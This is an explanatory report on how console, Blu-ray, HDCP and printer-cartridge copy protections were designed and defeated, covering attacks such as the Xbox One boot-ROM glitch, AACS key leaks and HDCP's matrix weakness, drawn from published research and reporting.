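| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | Signed and encrypted software, hypervisor, fuses, isolated processor core | 4 years | Copied games, homebrew |
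| Xbox 360 | 2005 | Signed and encrypted software, encrypted memory, hypervisor, fuses | 12 months | Linux, homebrew |
| GameCube | 2001 | Encrypted start-up | 12 months | Homebrew |
| iPod | 2001 | Checksum | Under 12 months | Linux |
| Nintendo DS | 2004 | Signed and encrypted programs | 6 months | Homebrew |
| Xbox | 2001 | Signed and encrypted start-up, signed programs | 4 months | Linux, homebrew |
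| dbox2 (pay-TV receiver) | 2000 | Signed kernel | 3 months | Linux |
| PlayStation Portable | 2004 | Signed start-up and programs | 2 months | Homebrew |
| Wii | 2006 | Encrypted start-up | 1 month | Linux |
| Apple TV | 2007 | Signed bootloader | 2 weeks | Linux |
| iPhone | 2007 | Signed and encrypted start-up and programs | 11 days | Homebrew, use on other phone networks |
| iPad | 2010 | Signed and encrypted start-up and programs | 1 day | Homebrew |

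The two most elaborate designs lasted longest, but the rest of the table gives little support to the fairly clear correlation Steil saw between the quality of the protection and how long it lasted. The iPhone's signed and encrypted software lasted 11 days, while the iPod may have lasted for months with only a checksum, a simple test for changed data. Steil thought the GameCube survived because hackers were busy with the more powerful Xbox, and that later devices fell faster because more people had become interested in hacking. If so, hackers' interest mattered at least as much as the strength of the protection.

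The table also includes only attacks that ran unapproved software, so it lists the Xbox 360 at 12 months, although its owners could play copied games after six months.

### Would hobbyists leave an open console alone?

Steil argued that the PlayStation 3 held out so long because skilled hobbyists had little reason to attack it. Sony sold the console with a feature called OtherOS, which let owners install Linux, although a hypervisor blocked Linux from using some of the hardware. According to Steil, hobbyists who want to run Linux or homebrew usually do the difficult early work, and companies then use it to make modchips for people who want to play copied games. A manufacturer that lets hobbyists run their own software may therefore prevent both the first hack and the modchips that follow.

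The PlayStation 3 was a test of this idea, because Sony changed its policy partway through the console's life:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2009 | Sony launches a slimmer model without OtherOS |
| January 2010 | George Hotz breaks into the hypervisor, but not the rest of the security system |
| April 2010 | Sony removes OtherOS from older consoles that install an update, which owners need for online play |
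| August 2010 | The Australian company OzMods announces PSJailbreak, a USB device that runs homebrew and copied games |
| December 2010 | fail0verflow reveals a failure in Sony's software signatures |

In *Console Hacking 2010*, fail0verflow members bushing, marcan and colleagues (2010) argued that how long the PlayStation 3 held out should be measured from when Sony closed the console. By that measure it lasted 12 months instead of four years, no longer than the Xbox 360 in Steil's table.

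Readers of Steil's article disputed this history in the comments. Several pointed out that Hotz had started working on the console before Sony removed OtherOS from older models, and one thought he attacked it because nobody else had succeeded. Another replied that Hotz began after the slim model appeared and was looking for flaws it might share with the older models. Hotz also used OtherOS to find his exploit, so an open console can help attackers get started, even though it may give hobbyists less reason to attack.

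PSJailbreak fits the theory less well. A company developed it to sell, and Steil himself accepted that piracy seemed to have been a key motive. One reader doubted that anyone could have built it in the four months after the April update. Counting from the slim model gives 11 months, which is more plausible, but we cannot tell from the timing alone why the company built it.

Steil's evidence on motives is also weaker than he suggested. He wrote that none of the hacks in his table was done to run copied games, yet the table lists piracy as the purpose of the PlayStation 2 hack. The table also leaves out the Xbox 360 drive attack. Domke defended the omission, saying that the attack was separate from the one that first allowed homebrew, but he agreed that its motive was piracy.

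Hackers' own accounts may not settle whether their motive was homebrew or piracy. One anonymous commenter claimed to have developed a hack for piracy and restricted copied games only to protect himself. Domke replied that companies rarely pay for the first break of a console because they cannot know whether the research will find anything. Hobbyists accept that risk because they enjoy the work. Bounties now give some researchers, such as Jordy, a financial motive that Steil's division between homebrew and piracy doesn't cover.

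One console is not enough evidence to separate the effect of Linux from that of a stronger design. Later consoles only loosely support fail0verflow's 12-month figure. The Switch held out for 13 months and the Switch 2 for 16, but the Xbox One held out for more than twelve years.

These hobbyists are a small share of owners. Bushing and colleagues counted about one million users of the Homebrew Channel, the main way to start homebrew on the Wii, among 73 million consoles. If Steil is right, a manufacturer could gain years of protection by satisfying roughly one customer in 70. Satisfying hobbyists would not stop people who want to do what the lock is meant to prevent.

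## Why did the Xbox One last more than twelve years?

The Xbox One went on sale in November 2013, and nobody presented a full break of its main protection until March 2026. No other console that hackers have broken lasted even half as long, which makes it the most encouraging example for companies that want to keep a device locked. OpenCritic's *The Xbox One, Once Dubbed Microsoft’s “Most Secure Product Ever”* quotes Dave Weston, Microsoft's director of operating-system security, calling it "the most secure product Microsoft has ever produced". But the console sold poorly and let hobbyists run their own software, so people may also have had less reason to attack it.

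### A design built around the price of ten games

Tony Chen led the console's security development from 2011 to 2013, according to his Microsoft profile. His team first considered how much an owner might spend on an attack. Altering a chip with 28-nanometre features would cost far more than an owner could save by copying games, so the team treated the inside of the main chip as safe. They trusted nothing outside it and, 3mdeb reported, assumed owners would attack every pin. The disc drive, which pirates had altered on the Xbox 360, now checked its own firmware at start-up.

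The Xbox 360's main processor could read important keys, so anyone who took control of that processor could learn them. Harrison and colleagues noted that only the security processor could read such keys on the Xbox One.

Once the console had started, a hypervisor ran the hardware drivers, the apps and the games in separate virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. The chip encrypted each virtual machine's memory with a different key, so data from one was unreadable to another. Microsoft also changed keys between software versions. According to the RE//verse abstract, this meant that someone who broke one version could not decrypt or run later ones.

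Microsoft's target of making an attack cost more than ten games, or about $600, is harder to meet than it sounds, because customers can share the cost of research. Suppose a developer spends *F* on research and sells a modchip to *n* people, who each also pay *c* for parts and fitting. To break even, the developer has to charge enough to bring each customer's total cost to

*F*/*n* + *c*

If the research costs $1 million and the parts and fitting cost $50 per console, the total cost per buyer falls below $600 once about 1,800 people buy the modchip. Expensive research protects a popular console only if the attack is also expensive to repeat, or if the manufacturer can block it before the modchip's developer recovers the cost of the research. Microsoft could not block an attack on the boot ROM.

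### Nineteen kilobytes of code

The boot ROM was about 64 KB and contained about 19 KB of executable code, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*. Microsoft could check such a small program thoroughly, and nobody is known to have found a software flaw in it. A commenter in *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*, a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, wrote that someone had recovered the code by examining the chip under an electron microscope. Having the code barely helped, because it contained no bugs to exploit.

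Attackers could still try glitching, which had worked on the Xbox 360. The table lists the boot ROM's main defences against it. The figures come from The CyberSec Guru's *How the Xbox One Was Finally Hacked After 12 Years*, a detailed second-hand account of Markus Gaasedelen's 2026 talk.

| Defence | Effect on an attacker |
|---|---|
| 37 random delays, which made up about half of the 300,000 instructions | The same step came at a different time on each start |
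| No usable reset line or clock control | The Xbox 360 attack would not work |
| Diagnostic codes switched off by fuses | The attacker could not follow the program's progress |
| Error-correcting codes stored with the instructions | The processor could detect an instruction that had changed on its way from the ROM |
| 13 checkpoints with a running hash | The console restarted if the program skipped a step |
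| 12 restricted memory regions | Taking over one part of the program gave little control over the rest |

### How Bliss worked

Gaasedelen is a professional security researcher. RET2's *Engineering Blog* describes how he and a colleague attacked a smart speaker for Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, in 2024. But according to The CyberSec Guru, he had never glitched a chip before he began work on the Xbox One early that year.

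At first Gaasedelen had no way to see what the boot ROM was doing. He measured the console's power use until he found the supply line that probably fed the security processor, then built a circuit that briefly shorted this line to ground. About 2,000 instructions after a restart, the boot ROM checked the fuses that disabled its diagnostic codes. He disrupted this check with voltage drops lasting 100 to 200 nanoseconds. After hundreds of restarts, the codes reappeared and he could follow the program.

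Gaasedelen then looked for a way to run his own code. The boot ROM copied the header of the next program from flash memory, where he could store any data he liked. While copying, the processor held this data in its registers (small internal stores). It then restored the registers' earlier contents, including the address of the code to run next. When a glitch disrupted this step, his data stayed in the registers and the processor jumped to an address he had chosen. The memory restrictions still applied, so he could do little with this control.

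He removed the restrictions by attacking an earlier step, in which the boot ROM set up the 12 memory regions in a loop and then switched on the hardware that enforced them. A glitch during the loop made the processor leave it early and skip the instruction to switch on the hardware. The finished attack, which he called Bliss, glitches this loop and then the copying routine during the same start-up.

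The random delays did not prevent this, because the console produced timing signals shortly before each glitch. Just before the boot ROM ran, the chip read three fuse lines, and each read caused a voltage dip of about 50 millivolts. Gaasedelen amplified the dips and glitched the loop 268 microseconds later, with an uncertainty of 175 nanoseconds. For the copying routine, he could take the timing from the flash memory's data line. Harrison and colleagues recommend that designers look for such signals, since an attacker can use them to restart the timing after a delay.

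Semiconductor Engineering reported that each of the two glitches worked about 1% of the time, so both worked in about one start in 10,000. Finding the right settings took millions of restarts, partly because disabling the memory restrictions changed the timing of the later glitch. The restarts wore out several flash chips. At one restart a second, 10,000 attempts would take nearly three hours, but The CyberSec Guru put the wait at one to 30 minutes. That implies either about ten restarts a second or a higher success rate after tuning.

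Bliss takes control before the console checks the next program's signature, and it allows unsigned code to run at every level. Gaasedelen used it to read the fuses and decrypt the later start-up stages. Anyone repeating the attack needs a cheap microcontroller, a transistor and three or four wires, and has to remove some capacitors from the circuit board. The parts cost far less than ten games, so the original console no longer meets Microsoft's target unless the labour is very expensive. TechSpot reported speculation that someone might turn Bliss into a modchip, but nobody is known to have sold one.

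### Which consoles are vulnerable?

According to KitGuru, Gaasedelen said that Bliss works only on the original Xbox One model, released in 2013. The CyberSec Guru reported that by the end of 2014 Microsoft had switched on monitors that detect sudden voltage drops. If so, later units of the original model may also be safe. Weston's 2018 slides list glitch protection among the features of the Xbox One X. The One S, the One X and the current Xbox Series consoles also split the start-up work between two security processors.

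Gaasedelen suspects that an attacker could glitch the logic that reads the monitors, but he has no plans to try. The later models may therefore have survived because of their extra protection, or because nobody has put as much work into attacking them.

### Earlier partial breaks

Hackers had found flaws in the console's software long before Bliss. ConsoleMods Wiki's *Xbox One:Scene History* lists one from 2017 that let owners copy saved games off the console, edit them and put them back. A flaw in the Edge web browser looked more promising, but Edge could communicate only while the console had a valid connection to Microsoft's online service, which required the latest update. Xbox One Research's *FAQ* explained that nobody could therefore use the flaw offline or without Microsoft being able to detect it.

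In July 2024 Emma Kirkpatrick and Lander Brandt released Collateral Damage, the attack on the SystemOS kernel. De Meo noted in *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online* that it gave owners control of the same environment as Microsoft's official developer mode and did not allow piracy. One of the attack's developers later wrote on Hacker News that it was not really a proper hack of the console, because it did not reach the operating system that controls the hardware.

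That month, other researchers used a flaw in the game *Warhammer: Vermintide 2* to copy decrypted games off the console. By mid-August Microsoft had fixed the kernel flaw and withdrawn the app that Collateral Damage relied on, according to Xbox One Research (2024). Nobody is known to have used either attack to play copied games on an Xbox One.

The boot ROM may have lasted about ten and a half years rather than twelve. According to one entry in ConsoleMods Wiki, a user called Doom, which is Gaasedelen's nickname, ran code in the boot ROM on 12 May, apparently in 2024. He may still have been working inside the memory restrictions at that point, and he did not present the complete attack for almost two more years.

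### Was the PlayStation 4 also uncracked?

In the abstract for his 2019 talk, Chen claimed that the PlayStation 4 had also gone nearly six years without anyone cracking it for piracy or cheating. He presented the two consoles as ending a long trend in which hackers had modified every earlier console to play copied games.

Chen was wrong about the PlayStation 4. Kotaku's *The ‘Unhackable’ Xbox One Has Finally Been Hacked, 12 Years After Release* dates the PlayStation 4's first jailbreak to 2016. *Exploit Writeups*, a collection on the software-sharing site GitHub, explains how to take control of the kernel on firmware versions 4.05 and 4.55. Owners could play copied games by 2018. Chen may have meant that consoles with the latest firmware were secure, but his abstract didn't limit the claim to them. Without the PlayStation 4, only one console supports the trend he described.

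### Good engineering or too little interest?

The PlayStation 4 is also the most useful comparison, because Sony launched it in the same month as the Xbox One. Hackers who controlled the PlayStation 4's kernel could run copied games. The Collateral Damage exploit also gave hackers control of a kernel on the Xbox One, but only the one for apps. The separation between virtual machines limited the damage, which a lack of interest among hackers cannot explain.

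Differences in popularity complicate the comparison. The PlayStation 4 outsold the Xbox One by two to one, according to Kotaku, so a successful attack on the PlayStation 4 had more potential users. Still, the Xbox One had a sizable market share, which a commenter on Hacker News put at about 46% in the United States and 35% worldwide.

Kotaku also repeated a popular explanation from the YouTube channel Modern Vintage Gamer that the official developer mode removed most people's reason to hack the console. Since 2016 the mode has let owners install homebrew apps and emulators, programs that run games from older machines. This explanation fits Steil's view that hobbyists do the hardest early work on a console. But the Xbox One didn't have the mode for its first two years, and hackers had broken most earlier consoles within two years of release. The mode also didn't help people who wanted to play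 copied games. Nor did it offer attackers an easy way in, as OtherOS had on the PlayStation 3, because a console in developer mode loads a different set of keys and cannot decrypt ordinary games.

Pirates may have had little reason to hack the Xbox One because they could get copied PC versions of its games instead. Commenters on Hacker News noted that the console had few big exclusive titles. This explanation is plausible, but none of the commenters had figures for how many people chose the PC for this reason. It also doesn't explain why researchers who enjoy the challenge took so long to hack the console.

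Online bans are a weaker explanation, because owners of a hacked Xbox 360 or PlayStation 4 also risked losing online play, and many hacked their consoles anyway. Compulsory updates probably mattered more. They made the Edge flaw useless, and Microsoft could enforce them because the security design included server checks on what software a console was running.

Gaasedelen's quick progress is the best evidence that few capable people had tried to break the Xbox One before him. He was new to glitching, yet he finished in about two years, and if the wiki's date is right, he was running code in the boot ROM within months. Someone with his skill and persistence might have broken the console much earlier. But he had help that was not available in 2013. He drew heavily on Chen's 2019 talk, according to a commenter on Hacker News, and used AI to write software that simulated the boot ROM so he could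 rehearse attacks without the hardware. Other people may also have tried and given up without telling anyone, which would make the console seem a less attractive target than it was.

Good engineering and weak demand probably reinforced each other. The engineering meant that a break took years of specialist work, and the developer mode and the PC left fewer people who wanted one. One console is not enough to measure the two effects separately. The Xbox One also lasted the longest of the ten consoles that hackers have broken, and whichever console lasted longest probably owed some of its lead to luck. The Xbox Series consoles have gone six years without a full public break, but they add little independent evidence because they share the Xbox One's basic design, developer mode and online service.

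The protection also didn't need to last twelve years. Microsoft stopped making the Xbox One in 2020, so the protection outlasted the console's sales by several years and met Microsoft's own commercial standard. Microsoft set that standard with attackers in mind who wanted to save the price of ten games, so we can infer little from the console's long life about how it would have fared against a motivated laboratory with a focused ion beam.

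## What happened to the shared secrets behind Blu-ray and HDCP?

While a console only has to accept its own manufacturer's games, a film disc has to play on machines from many companies, including models released after the disc was made. The film industry therefore gave all licensed players secrets that were shared or mathematically related, so one careless manufacturer could put every disc at risk.

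The Content Scramble System (CSS), which protects DVDs, was an early example of the danger. Each manufacturer received a secret player key, and each disc stored about 400 copies of its own key, each encrypted with a different player key. In 1999 hackers took a key from a poorly protected software player for PCs and released DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs. In principle, the licensor could have blocked that player from new discs by omitting its copy of the disc key. But CSS keys were only 40 bits long and the cipher was weak, so other people soon worked out the remaining player keys, and blocking one player became pointless.

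### A tree of keys

The Advanced Access Content System (AACS) protects Blu-ray and its short-lived rival, HD DVD. Its designers chose the standard AES cipher with 128-bit keys. They also expected some players to leak their keys, and looked for an efficient way to stop those players from playing future discs. *Advanced Access Content System* (2019), the specification from the licensing body AACS LA, describes the method.

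Each disc holds one or more copies of a media key, all of them encrypted. A player must decrypt one copy to unlock the film.

In a simplified system with only eight players, numbered 1 to 8, AACS LA arranges its keys in a tree, like the bracket of a knockout tournament, with one player at the end of each branch. A one-way function turns each key into the two keys below it, so anyone who has a key can calculate the keys beneath it but not those above. Each player can calculate every key in the tree except those on the path from its own position to the top. Player 3 therefore can't calculate key 3, but the other seven players can. Players 1 to 4 also have a smaller tree of their own, as do players 5 to 8. The table shows how AACS LA can use these trees to exclude players.

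| Players to exclude | Keys used to encrypt the media key | Players that can decrypt it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Key 3 in the full tree | 1, 2 and 4 to 8 |
| 3 and 4 | The key directly above 3 and 4 in the full tree | 1, 2 and 5 to 8 |
| 3 and 6 | Key 3 in the tree for players 1 to 4, and key 6 in the tree for players 5 to 8 | 1, 2 and 4 with the first copy; 5, 7 and 8 with the second |

The real tree has room for 2<sup>31</sup> players, or about two billion. A disc needs an average of 1.28 encrypted copies of the media key for each excluded player, and each copy is 16 bytes. Excluding 1,000 players scattered around the tree would therefore take only about 20 kilobytes.

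Players don't need to store many keys either, because they can calculate most of the ones they need. Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues (2024) found in *SGX.Fail* that a licensed PC player received 253 keys, enough for a section of the tree with about four million places. The full tree has 512 such sections.

AACS LA cannot change discs that people have already bought, so a leaked key still opens every disc made before AACS LA revoked it.

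### The race of 2007

Hackers looked for keys in the memory of software players, which ran on PCs they controlled, rather than trying to break the cipher or the tree. Much of the work took place in public on Doom9, an internet forum about video.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2006 | A hacker called muslix64 shows how to obtain title keys, each of which opens one film |
| 11 February 2007 | arnezami finds a processing key that opens every disc on sale |
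| 24 February 2007 | News spreads that ATARI Vampire has found the device key of WinDVD 8, a software player |
| 6 April 2007 | AACS LA announces updates that give software players new keys |
| Mid-May 2007 | The company SlySoft updates its copying program, AnyDVD, to use a key from another player |
| 22 May 2007 | The first discs that exclude the leaked keys go on sale |

Some of these keys opened many more discs than others. As Princeton CITP explained, copiers who relied on title keys needed somebody to buy each new disc, extract its key and publish it. A device key opens any disc that its player can play. The player uses its device keys to calculate processing keys, which decrypt the media key. In the forum post that announced the discovery of a processing key, arnezami (2007) asked owners of other discs for data to confirm that the key worked on them too.

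One processing key opened every film because all the discs then on sale used the same set of 512. Princeton CITP's *AACS* argued that AACS LA could easily have used different sets on different discs. arnezami would then have needed many keys, and each key would have helped AACS LA identify the player it came from. AACS also had a feature for tracing leaks, but the Princeton researchers had not seen a disc that used it. One commenter objected that reusing processing keys was normal because they were meant to distribute access, not to trace leaks. Another thought the industry was still learning to produce the discs. Either way, the specification was much stronger than what AACS LA put into use.

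AACS LA tried to have the processing key removed from websites, which led people to republish it more than a million times, according to Boing Boing (2007). Excluding the leaked keys worked better but took three months, because the licence gave manufacturers 90 days' notice to update their players before new discs stopped working on them. Manufacturers also had to restructure their software, because hackers could otherwise have found the new keys the same way.

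In Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007), the computer scientist Ed Felten wrote that the crucial number was the hackers' reaction time. He guessed that they would extract keys from the updated players within about three weeks. If AACS LA then needed 90 days to exclude each new key, copiers would lack a working key for 21 days in every 111, or about a fifth of the time. Discs released during those 21 days would be protected only until hackers extracted the next key, which would open those discs too.

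SlySoft beat Felten's guess. It had extracted a key from a different player and kept it secret until AACS LA had excluded all the published keys. It started using the key less than a week before the new discs went on sale, so they had no protected period. Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) pointed out that attackers could collect several keys in advance and release them one at a time.

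AACS LA could find out which key AnyDVD used. A commenter suggested making a test disc that only half the possible players could decrypt, trying it with AnyDVD, and repeating the test on whichever half contained the key. Thirty-one such tests would identify one player among two billion. The delay came from the notice period and from pressing and shipping new discs, which would have taken several weeks on its own.

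AACS had another way to exclude a software player, but it was easier to defeat. A PC's disc drive stored a list of banned programs and was supposed to withhold a number they needed to decrypt the film. In April 2007, commenters on Felten's post discussed altered firmware for the Xbox 360's HD DVD drive that gave the number to any program. The list worked only if the drive enforced it. The key tree doesn't have this weakness, because an excluded player lacks the necessary key no matter how its owner modifies it.

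The contest continued for years. Hackers regularly found new keys in places such as software updates and PlayStation 3 firmware, according to *Full AACSess*, a Chaos Computer Club summary of a conference talk. Van Schaik and colleagues compared the exclusion lists on published discs and found that AACS LA had banned 45 players between versions 61 and 70, and a single block of 1,000 between versions 70 and 72. Revocation worked as its designers intended, but it mostly delayed the copying of new films.

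### BD+ and the ten-year forecast

Blu-ray had a second layer of protection called BD+, which HD DVD lacked. Each film protected by BD+ came with its own small program, which the player ran in a virtual machine. The program could check for signs of a hacked player. It could also repair parts of the video that the studio had deliberately damaged, so someone who only decrypted the disc would get a faulty copy. A studio could respond to a break by writing a different program for its next film, without waiting for manufacturers to change their players.

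The licensor, BD+ Technologies (2007), announced on 28 June that its licensing programme was complete. Less than two weeks later, Slashdot's *Analyst Says Blu-ray DRM Safe For 10 Years* (2007) reported a forecast by Richard Doherty, a media analyst at the Envisioneering Group. Doherty thought nobody was likely to breach BD+ for ten years, and that a breach would affect only "one film and one player". Slashdot took the quotation from a forum post that quoted a magazine, so the wording may not be exact.

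SlySoft soon said it had found a way round BD+, according to TechRadar's *'Unbreakable' BD+ Blu-ray protection cracked*. About five months after the specification came out, the company released a test version of AnyDVD that copied some BD+ discs. BetaNews' *Some Blu-ray BD+ Equipped Discs Now Duplicable, But For How Long?* reported that users had trouble with five films, most of the BD+ titles then on sale.

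Doherty's forecast was still badly wrong, because the protection he expected to last a decade lasted only a few months. He was right that studios could make copiers start again by changing the program. But every program had to run on the same kind of virtual machine so that ordinary players could use it. A copying program that imitated this machine accurately could therefore let each film's own program repair the video, so the damage would extend well beyond one film and one player.

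### 4K discs and Intel SGX

For 4K Blu-ray discs, AACS LA introduced a second version of AACS and kept its specification secret. It also imposed stricter rules on PCs, where most of the earlier leaks had started. CyberLink's PowerDVD was the only licensed software player. *Intel's dropping of SGX prevents Ultra HD Blu-Ray playback on PCs* (Brinkmann, 2022) listed the main technical requirements as AACS 2.0, version 2.2 of the cable encryption HDCP, and a processor with Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX).

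SGX is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor meant to keep code and data safe from the machine's operator. Its programs run in enclaves, whose memory even the operating system should not be able to read. PowerDVD came without AACS keys. Its enclave sent CyberLink a signed attestation that it was running on a genuine Intel processor, and CyberLink's server then sent the enclave the keys.

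Researchers had already found several ways to extract secrets from SGX, and Intel had released fixes. But to restore a processor's trusted status, the owner had to update the BIOS, the start-up software on the PC's motherboard. Van Schaik and colleagues examined the updates that six manufacturers had published for six SGX flaws. After a flaw became public, the typical manufacturer took 52 days to release updates for half of the products it eventually fixed. The fastest took 25 days and the slowest 125. Many owners probably never installed the updates.

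CyberLink could tell from an attestation that a processor was out of date. It sent the keys to such processors anyway, because refusing would have stopped many paying customers from watching their discs.

Van Schaik and colleagues used Foreshadow, an attack published in 2018, to extract the attestation key from an unpatched laptop processor. This key let them sign a false statement that CyberLink's program was running inside SGX, when it was running where they could watch it. The server sent them the AACS keys. They then adapted VLC, a free video player, and used it to play an unaltered 4K disc on a Linux computer without SGX. They considered the new version of AACS well designed and attributed its defeat to its reliance on SGX.

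The team recommended that CyberLink divide its customers into small groups with different keys, so that AACS LA could exclude one group after a leak without affecting the others. The team predicted on its website, *SGX.Fail: How Stuff Gets eXposed*, that CyberLink would probably keep accepting outdated processors, because it could not expect people to update a BIOS to watch a film.

The attack made little difference to people who copied 4K films, because they already had another method. In *AACSv2 UHD DRM finally fully cracked?*, a forum discussion among users of the copying program MakeMKV, MrPenguin (2024) noted that the researchers appeared to have published only hashes of their keys. Another user explained that copiers relied on keys for individual discs. Anyone can use a disc's key once somebody has shared it, so the main inconvenience was waiting for the newest titles.

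Paying customers lost more. Intel removed SGX, which PCs need to play 4K Blu-ray discs, from its desktop and laptop processors starting with the 11th generation, and confirmed that PCs with the newer chips could not play the discs. According to users on the VideoHelp forum, PowerDVD can no longer play the physical discs at all, but it can play copies made with MakeMKV.

Van Schaik and colleagues also attacked the Secret Network, a blockchain that offers private transactions. Every computer that processed them held the same 32-byte secret inside SGX. The team bought a server with a known flaw, joined the network in the ordinary way and extracted the secret. With it, they could decrypt every private transaction since 2020. The flaw had been public since August 2022, but Intel did not plan to withdraw its approval from unpatched machines until March 2023. After the team reported its findings,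 Intel brought the date forward to November 2022 for some machines and January 2023 for others. Within days, the network stopped new computers from joining, and it later changed its secret. The change protects only transactions made after it, just as excluding a Blu-ray player protects only discs released afterwards.

### How HDCP's keys work

A player has to send the film to a screen, however well the disc is protected. High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) encrypts the video on the cable between them and checks that the screen is a licensed device. Its first specification, Intel's *High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System*, dates from February 2000.

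Each device has a public vector *v*, a list of 20 zeros and 20 ones in some order, and a private key *u*, a list of 40 secret numbers. When two devices connect, they exchange public vectors. Each device then adds up the numbers in its private key at the positions where the other device's vector has a 1. Both get the same total and use it as their shared key.

The totals match because the licensor calculates every private key from one secret matrix *S*, using the formula *u* = *Sv*. The real matrix is 40 by 40, and the arithmetic is modulo 2<sup>56</sup>. The toy version below uses a matrix with rows (3, 5) and (5, 2) and arithmetic modulo 16.

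| Device | Public vector | Private key |
|---|---|---|
| Disc player | (1, 0) | (3, 5) |
| Screen | (1, 1) | (8, 7) |

The disc player combines its private key with the screen's public vector and gets 3 × 1 + 5 × 1 = 8. The screen does the same with the player's vector and gets 8 × 1 + 7 × 0 = 8.

Now suppose an attacker extracts both private keys. Subtracting the player's public vector from the screen's gives (0, 1). Because the formula is linear, subtracting the private keys gives the private key for that new vector:

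(8, 7) − (3, 5) = (5, 2)

The attacker now has (3, 5) and (5, 2), which are the two columns of the licensor's matrix. With the matrix, they can calculate any device's private key from its public vector, even if they have never touched the device.

### Forty devices reveal everything

*A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues, 2001) showed that the same method works on the real matrix. An attacker needs the private keys of 40 devices whose public vectors are sufficiently independent, and an ordinary PC can then calculate the matrix in seconds. In simulations, 40 randomly chosen devices were enough 29.5% of the time, 44 were enough 94% of the time, and 50 were enough 99.9% of the time. Because devices reveal their public vectors freely, an attacker can check that a set of devices is suitable before opening any of them.

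A licensed manufacturer could also get the keys without opening any devices, by buying 10,000 sets for $16,000. The licensor was therefore in effect selling its master secret to every customer.

HDCP let the licensor blacklist devices with leaked keys, but an attacker with the matrix could produce new keys not on the list. A simpler attack used a device that repeated back whatever public vector it received and calculated the matching private key. No blacklist could stop it, because it always used the identity of the genuine device at the other end of the cable.

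HDCP's flaw came from an attempt to save money. Its designers told Crosby and colleagues that they had wanted a circuit with fewer than 10,000 logic gates, which ruled out the usual public-key methods. The researchers estimated that a secure design would have needed just under 30,000. Because the weakness was in the mathematics, manufacturers could not avoid it by building their devices more carefully.

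Princeton CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better* (2006) found no sign that the research had changed Hollywood's plans to rely on HDCP.

### The master key leak

In September 2010 someone posted a list of numbers online that appeared to be HDCP's master key. According to Silicon UK's *Intel Admits Theft Of Copy Protection Protocol*, Intel confirmed two days after the first reports that the key was genuine, but did not know how anyone had obtained it. The person responsible may have used the method from 2001, or the key may have leaked from someone with legitimate access. The licensor could not replace the key without making existing televisions and players incompatible with new ones.

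The weakness had been public for nine years by then, but that doesn't mean HDCP resisted attack for nine years. Someone could have calculated the matrix much earlier and kept it private. Few people had a reason to try, because copying the disc directly gave a better result with less effort.

Intel played down the leak. A spokesman told Fox News that anyone who wanted to use the key would have to make a computer chip. Fourteen months later, Tim Güneysu of Ruhr University Bochum and Benno Lomb, a final-year student, showed that an off-the-shelf board was enough. It had a configurable chip, an FPGA, so they didn't have to make their own. They connected the board between a Blu-ray player and a screen without HDCP, decrypted the video and sent it to the screen.

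Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Checkmate! RUB researchers outsmart copy protection HDCP* (2011) put the cost of materials for the attack at about €200. The board normally sold for $349, or $199 to universities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel HDCP Cracked Using $350 Hardware Kit*. Güneysu didn't expect pirates to be very interested, because they had simpler methods. He was more concerned about governments and armed forces that might rely on HDCP to keep video secret.

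### HDCP 2

Intel already had a replacement, HDCP 2, when the Bochum team announced its results. HDCP 2 is a separate protocol that uses standard public-key cryptography instead of the matrix, so collecting private keys from 40 devices does not reveal a master secret. But new equipment often has to work with older screens and players, so the Bochum team expected the old weakness to persist for years.

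Independent researchers paid little attention to HDCP 2 at first. When the cryptographer Matthew Green analysed it in Cryptography Engineering's *Reposted* (2012), he could not find any earlier serious review. No leak of HDCP 2's central signing key comparable to the 2010 leak has become public. This is only weak evidence that the protocol is secure, because copiers can still decrypt a 4K disc directly, which gives them less reason to attack HDCP.

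## Who defeated printer cartridge locks, and how?

Printer makers often sell printers at a low margin and earn their money on ink and toner, much as console makers do with games. Other companies can refill used cartridges, or make their own, and sell them for less. Manufacturers have therefore fitted cartridges with chips that identify them as genuine, starting with Xerox's N24 printer in 1996. Most of the people who defeated these chips were engineers at established companies, not hobbyists or pirates. Anderson noted in *Tamper Resistance* that both the printer makers and the companies defeating their chips act lawfully, whereas sellers of pirate pay-TV cards risked prison.

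### What the chip does

A typical cartridge lock uses a message authentication code (MAC), which is like a hash except that calculating it requires a secret key. Each check has four steps:

1. The printer sends the cartridge's chip a random number, *c*.
2. The chip uses its secret key, *K*, to calculate MAC(*K*, *c*) and sends back the result.
3. The printer does the same calculation.
4. If the results match, the printer works normally. If they differ, it refuses to print or, on some models, prints at a lower resolution.

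Because *c* changes every time, a counterfeit chip cannot pass by repeating an old answer. But the printer must also contain *K*, so the customer owns two devices that hold the secret. A manufacturer can give each cartridge its own key, but the printer must then be able to compute every key.

Many chips also record how much ink or toner is left, so a refilled cartridge still registers as empty. Refillers could reset the chip on older Epson cartridges. RTM World's *Dastardly Killer Chips Used for Good as Well as Evil* explained that they cannot reset the chips on newer cartridges, so they fit a replacement chip from another company.

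### An industry that copies chips

Static Control Components, an American company that makes replacement chips, had about 1,000 employees in 2004. Ten years later it released dozens of new chips in two weeks, according to ENX Magazine's *Static Control Launches More Than 50 Replacement Chips in Two Weeks* (2014). Some were for cartridges sold only in certain regions, such as Latin America or India.

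The Chinese group Ninestar, which already owned Apex Microelectronics (now Geehy), bought Static Control in 2015. Geehy shipped about 457 million chips in 2022. That total includes chips for products other than printers, but Ninestar reported that printer chips brought in RMB 1.3 billion (about $189 million), roughly two-thirds of Geehy's revenue.

A compatible chip normally appears six to 18 months after a new printer is launched. Its price is highest in the first three years after launch, while few companies can supply one, and falls as competitors catch up. The table shows the results of Megain, a smaller Chinese chip maker. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the chips.

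| Year | Chips sold | Average price | Gross margin on chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 13.2 million | RMB 16.8 | 50% |
| 2019 | 17.1 million | RMB 8.8 | 58% |
| 2024 | 15.3 million | RMB 7.6 | 39% |
| 2025 | 17.3 million | RMB 3.3 | 10% |

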